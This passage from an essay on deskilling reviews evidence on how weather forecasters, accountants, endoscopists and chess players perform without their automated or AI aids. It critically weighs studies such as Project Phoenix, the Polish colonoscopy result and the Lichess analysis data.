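The forecaster's lead falls from 50% to 20% whether the guidance gets better or she gets worse. In the last row, her own error has doubled, but the published forecasts are much better than at the start, so a service that looked only at those would see only the improvement. Sukovich, Ralph and colleagues (2014), in *Extreme quantitative precipitation forecast performance at the weather prediction center*, found that forecasts of extreme rain improved between 2001 and 2011, but such a trend is weak evidence of what forecasters could do alone.

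The guidance also has its own record, so a service could in principle calculate h from g and the size of the lead. But the calculation assumes that forecasters form an independent estimate and combine it with the guidance in the best way, and neither assumption is safe when forecasters see the guidance first.

To tell the explanations apart, a weather service would need its forecasters to work without the guidance on a random sample of days, and to repeat this over the years. Running an old version of the guidance on current weather would help to distinguish changes in the forecasters' skill from changes in how hard the weather was to forecast. Comparing recruits with veterans would help to separate skill that was lost from skill that was never acquired.

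### Keeping forecasters in practice

In an experiment in Winnipeg in early 2001, three forecasters spent two weeks preparing public forecasts for Alberta, Saskatchewan and Manitoba. They started from the automated text forecast but had no other model output, working instead from radar, satellite images, and surface and upper-air observations. *Project Phoenix* (McCarthy, Purcell and Ball, 2007) reports that the team clearly beat the automated forecasts and also beat the official forecasts, which colleagues prepared with all the usual guidance.

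The centre repeated the test a few months later with the same result, then turned it into a training course. More than a dozen further groups took a one-week version, including one of senior staff and one of recent graduates. Every group's forecasts were much better than the automated ones and at least slightly better than the official ones.

These forecasters had evidently kept much of their skill, or could recover it within days. They may have done better than their colleagues because they spent their time on what the weather was doing instead of on comparing models. They also knew they were in a test, and may have had fewer other duties. The experiment was only partly a test of withdrawing guidance, since the teams kept the automated text and the comparison group had more guidance rather than none. It covered forecasts issued at noon and in the late afternoon, when the latest observations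 are most useful. Purcell and Carlsen report that the centre's official forecasts for the first two days improved considerably after 2001, which they credit to the revival of these short-term techniques and to detailed scoring.

Other services have relied more on feedback and knowledge of the guidance. Novak and colleagues recommend giving forecasters the most accurate guidance as a starting point, encouraging them to change it only when they are confident, and scoring the results almost immediately. They think this approach helped the center's forecasters nearly double their lead over the European model's rain forecasts between 2008 and 2012. The Weather Prediction Center (2014) reported that its annual winter training reached 84 local forecast offices that year, nearly 70% of the total. At Mount Washington Observatory in New Hampshire, researchers identified the weather patterns that preceded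 the largest MOS errors, so that new forecasters could learn when to distrust MOS without years of experience.

Such training teaches assisted performance, because it covers when to depart from a particular tool. Some of that knowledge becomes outdated when the tool changes. Huntemann and colleagues describe how changes to the main US model in 2010 and 2011 altered its biases and made the MOS forecasts worse. A forecaster's habits of correcting the forecasts would also have become outdated, even if she had forgotten nothing about the weather.

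### Machine-learning models and the forecaster's job

Weather services now also have models that learn to predict the weather from past data instead of calculating it from physics. Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025), at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, write in *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts* that these models are becoming good enough for routine use for some variables but, like physical models, have systematic biases. The team found that statistical correction improved their forecasts too. Forecasters will therefore still work beside corrected guidance, but they will have to learn a new set of errors, and software may remove the most regular ones before forecasters see them.

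Before these models came into use, Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues used webinars and panels to consider the future of forecasters' work in *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication* (2022). They expected forecasters to spend less time editing forecasts, perhaps doing so only for high-impact weather, and more time helping people such as emergency managers make decisions. They recommended training in computing, AI, probability and communication. In one scenario, several decades away, people would mainly develop algorithms, check forecasts and deal with users. The group considered a larger human role more likely, though most of its members were meteorologists, who have a professional interest in that conclusion.

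Lack of workforce training may slow the change. A National Weather Service review of its own AI work lists it as one of the obstacles to progress.

Snellman's objection about the athlete applies to a plan that reserves forecasters for dangerous weather. Such weather is rare, so forecasters would get little practice for the situations in which mistakes do the most harm. The Winnipeg course suggests a fairly inexpensive response. A service could have each forecaster work without the models for one week a year, then score the forecasts and keep the results. That would give forecasters some practice and produce a record of their unaided performance, which the profession stopped keeping when the guidance arrived.

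## Observed skill change among accountants, endoscopists and chess players

Weather services rarely see how well their forecasters perform without guidance. Researchers have been better able to observe the skills of accountants, endoscopists and chess players. Accountants struggled badly after their firm removed their software. Endoscopists who had an AI aid on only some days found fewer growths without it in a Polish study, but not in a later Norwegian trial or a three-year single-centre study. Chess players who had a computer analyse their losses went on to play slightly better, but possibly only because they were keener to improve.

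### Accountants who lost their software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. One of its units keeps records of clients' fixed assets, such as machines, cars and buildings. This is difficult because a company's accounts and its tax forms follow different rules for depreciation, the yearly write-down of an asset's value. For example, a client might write off €10,000 a year in its accounts for a machine that cost €100,000, while the tax rules let it deduct 25% of the remaining value each year. After two years, the accounts show €20,000 of depreciation and the tax forms show €43,750. The unit has to track this €23,750 gap, along with the gap for every other asset, and keep up with changes in the law.

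In 2008 the firm bought software that did this automatically. The accountants entered each asset's price and chose a depreciation method, and the software produced a report laid out like the tax form. The software rarely made mistakes. In 2015 managers who wanted one accounting system for the whole company replaced it with a product that lacked this function, and the accountants went back to spreadsheets.

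Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the differences in depreciation, because the accountants hadn't known that the software had been doing it. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's maker. The accountants then taught themselves the work again from old client files, the software's manual and the tax rules, and the firm made training compulsory. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

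Only part of this was deskilling in the strict sense. One accountant had handled fixed assets for years before the software arrived and told the researchers she now felt unsure how to do the task. Two colleagues who had joined at about the same time as the software knew the standard cases but had never learned the finer points. The firm had also made one person responsible for keeping up with the rules, and that person left soon after the change.

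### The circle of reliance and fading skill

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe two ways to cope with burdensome work. An accountant can do it attentively until practice makes it easy, which takes a long time, or she can hand it to software and get relief at once. Because the software works, she becomes complacent and stops following its steps, keeping up with the rules and checking its reports. As her skill fades, the task becomes harder for her to do herself, which gives her more reason to rely on the software.

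Managers can strengthen this circle. At this firm, relying on the software saved time and caused no visible problems, so managers encouraged training but didn't require it. The software could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations.

Huang and Vishnoi's delegation model has a similar loop. In the accounting case, neither the accountants nor their managers noticed the skill gap until the software was gone, because the accountants had never had to do the task without it.

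The evidence is 25 interviews with 16 people, most of them at the firm. The researchers never tested the accountants. They came across the skill loss while studying automation more generally and pursued it because it was a rare chance to see a loss that had already happened, so the case can't show how common such losses are. The errors in the balance sheets partly confirm the interviews. The study has no figures for the time the software saved or the cost of the mistakes, so the firm may still have benefited overall.

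Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Dowling and colleagues from 2008, as evidence that heavy reliance on decision aids can erode the skills of even very experienced auditors. They cite a 2008 study by McCall and colleagues as evidence of a similar effect with knowledge-management software. They distinguish declarative knowledge, such as knowing a rule, from procedural knowledge, which is knowing how to carry out a task. A written test of rules could therefore miss a loss of practical skill, or show a loss of knowledge that matters little because the auditor can look the rule up.

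Fixed-asset accounting differs from forecasting because tax law determines the right answer, so software that applies the law correctly is right nearly every time. A sales model is often wrong, and each surprising loss reminds the seller that she can't leave everything to it. But an accountant who forgets a step produces a balance sheet that doesn't match, and the tax agency complains, whereas a seller whose judgement has faded still produces a plausible percentage that no outside agency checks.

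### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of her skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used this rate to measure unaided performance at four Polish centres that introduced an AI aid in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres were in a randomised trial, so the aid switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

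The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were getting used to the aid. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

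Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when working without it. If so, the doctors may be making less effort without having lost ability, as may also have happened in Liu and colleagues' fraction trials. The doctors in Budzyń's study also did nearly half of their examinations without AI, so they were still practising the skill.

### Other explanations for the Polish result

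Results from the days when doctors used the AI give a reason for doubt. The detection rate with the aid on was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' unaided rate before they had it. An earlier randomised trial found that the same device raised detection by about a fifth, so if patients and doctors had stayed the same, the rate should have been about 34%. Either the doctors had become much less careful even with the aid on, or something else had changed.

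The centres' workload rose from 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one. Poland had suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, in ways that age and sex don't capture, and the reason for referral was unknown for 37% of the patients. Busier doctors may also have spent less time on each examination. The study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel, which would have been the most direct check.

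*Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists trends over time, changes in the mix of patients and seasonal variation as possible explanations. Budzyń and colleagues argue that a trend over time is unlikely, because such experienced doctors would not change much in a few months. That argument also counts against a real loss of skill in that time.

The fall varied widely between centres. At one centre the rate dropped from 39.7% to about 28%, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that centres with high starting rates may have drifted back towards their usual level. The published counts for the other three centres combined imply a fall from 24.7% to 20.2% (p ≈ 0.08 in a simple test). Leaving out the centre with the largest fall is bound to shrink the estimate, but the rate fell at all four centres.

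The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. This is only mildly reassuring, because they are so rare that the confidence interval includes an increase or decrease of about half.

If the fall was real, comparing work with and without a tool after its introduction can overstate the tool's benefit. After the introduction, the doctors' detection rate was 2.9 percentage points higher on days with AI than on days without it (25.3% against 22.4%), but no higher than their earlier unaided rate. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have overstated the value of AI for this reason. A sales firm could make the same mistake if it switched off its scoring model on alternate weeks and credited the model with the whole difference.

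### Later studies of endoscopists

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway before, during and after their use of an AI aid. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm the type of growth.

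| Examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians lost it altogether.

The aid helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it, but made no clear difference to the experienced ones. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. For the experienced doctors, the odds of a finding after removal were 0.93 times the original odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval is consistent with a fall of up to about five percentage points, but not with a relative fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69.

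The less experienced doctors' average detection rate was 36.3% in the last phase, against 31.9% at the start. This rise is more than half of their earlier gain, but most of it comes from a change in who did the examinations. Three of the seven doctors did only a few examinations in the last phase, and two of those three had the lowest detection rates at the start. If every doctor had kept her original rate, the average in the last phase would have been 35.8%.

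Pedersen and colleagues had expected the aid's benefit to last after its removal. Their trial had no group that never used the aid, so it can't measure the skilling effect that Wang and Baiocchi define. This matters most for the less experienced doctors, who had about 17 more months of practice between the first phase and the last. An unchanged rate means the aid did them no harm if they had already levelled off, but it could reflect slower learning if they would have improved in that time without AI.

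A longer study had a similar result for doctors who were already good. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists at one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched examinations. Unaided detection did not get worse. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, even in examinations without the aid, while those who started lower neither improved nor declined. The improvement is more convincing because people chosen for high starting rates usually have lower rates when measured again. However, the research team included developers of the aid, and the study had no beginners.

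The editorial also describes the Polish decline as worst among less experienced endoscopists, but all 19 of the Polish doctors were experienced. There is very little evidence on beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with an aid performed better examinations later, but they studied only six endoscopists.

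These studies come closer to forecasting than the accounting case does, because endoscopists judge uncertain evidence and the aid can be wrong. They also measure unaided work by experienced professionals, which the sales studies hardly do. But finding a growth mostly takes careful looking, while a sales forecast depends on weighing facts the seller already has. Like sellers, endoscopists get poor feedback. A doctor may not learn for years about the growths she missed, much as a seller never learns which neglected deals she could have won.

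### Chess players who ask for analysis

Chess players get much better feedback than endoscopists, and researchers can score every move they make. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, used games from Lichess, a free website where players can ask the chess program Stockfish to analyse a finished game. Stockfish rates each move and shows the best one. It is far stronger than any human. At his peak rating, Magnus Carlsen could expect to win about 12 games in 1,000 against it.

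The site shows whether someone requested analysis of a game but not who did. Riedl and Bogert therefore studied games against computer opponents, where the human player almost certainly made the request. Their data cover about 403,000 games by 52,251 people, with at most 50 games per person. They measured later performance by the accuracy of a player's moves on a scale from 0 to 100. Players choose those moves without the program's help, so this measures unaided skill.

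Players were about twice as likely to request an analysis after a win (21%) as after a loss (11%). Each additional standard deviation of skill raised the odds of analysing a loss by about 23% but hardly affected the odds of analysing a win.

In an earlier version of the research, *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert concluded that analysing losses improved later play and analysing wins made it worse. In the newer version, each analysed loss was likewise associated with a rise of 0.05 points in later accuracy, and each analysed win with a fall of 0.05. These effects are tiny, since ten analysed losses would add half a point, while accuracy typically varies by about 6.5 points from game to game and player to player.

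Riedl and Bogert no longer think that analysing losses with the program caused players to improve. A player who studies her losses is probably working hard at chess in other ways, and she might have improved just as much without the program. To remove the effect of motivation, they first predicted each player's use of the analysis from whether she had ever used the feature and how many games other people on the site had analysed that day. They treated the use that these didn't explain as a sign of motivation and included it in the regression. The estimated effect on later play then fell to zero for analysis of both wins and losses.

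This correction works only if the two predictors affect a player's results solely through her use of the analysis. The number of games that other people analyse may nearly meet that condition. Whether she has ever used the feature is less likely to meet it, since a keen player presumably explores the site sooner. The estimate of zero is therefore less certain than it looks, but the original claim that feedback on losses improves play is weaker still, because it doesn't account for changes in motivation.

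### Skill gaps and shared habits

Each analysis was associated with an improvement of 0.037 points for stronger players and 0.021 for weaker ones, and stronger players were also more likely to study their losses. Riedl and Bogert conclude that access to AI widens the skill gap. But these two figures don't correct for motivation. If analysis has no effect, the stronger players may have been improving faster anyway, and removing the program would not close the gap. Riedl and Bogert acknowledge that motivated players might have found another way to learn.

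In a sales team, the best sellers may likewise be the ones who open a report on why they lost a deal. A firm could remove this difference by sending the report to everybody after every loss, but that would help weaker sellers only if the report taught them something and they read it carefully. The chess data can't show whether this would work, because every player chose whether to look.

The players' openings also became more alike. Riedl and Bogert examined 42 updates to the website and classed 24 as concerning the analysis feature because their release notes contained the word "analysis", which is a rough method. In the 15 days after those 24 updates, the variety of opening moves across the site fell by 0.14 standard deviations, while it rose by 0.19 after the other 18. Riedl and Bogert acknowledge that players may simply have converged on better openings.

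Less variety can matter to a firm that averages its staff's forecasts. If n forecasters each have a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose ten sellers each forecast next quarter's revenue with a typical error of 10%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of 5.3%. If they all learn from the same model and the correlation rises to 0.6, the average's typical error rises to 8%, even though each seller is as accurate as before.

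The chess program gives feedback only after the player has made all her own decisions, so it resembles the calibration reports and error summaries of the feedback experiments more than it resembles automated scores. The chess evidence therefore can't show how seeing an answer first affects people. The players had little exposure to the program, as most analysed none of their games and the average was 1.2. Forecasters would also get much less reliable feedback, since a sales model may be wrong about why a deal failed.

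### Surveys of professionals who fear losing skills

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. These figures measure worry, and people can worry about a tool they have barely used. News coverage may add to the worry. The article presents the Polish result as a sign of how quickly AI can erode skills and doesn't mention the Norwegian trial, which had come out two weeks earlier.

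Lack of worry is no better a guide. The accountants saw no risk in relying on their software while they had it. One told Rinta-Kahila and colleagues that "there was no danger", because the software worked. This resembles the mistake of judging learning by current performance, which Soderstrom and Bjork describe.

Surveys could be more informative if researchers paired them with a test. A firm could ask each seller to predict how many of her next 50 deals she would rate on the correct side of 50% without the model, then have her rate those deals before seeing its scores. Comparing her prediction with the number she got right would show how accurately she judges her own skill.
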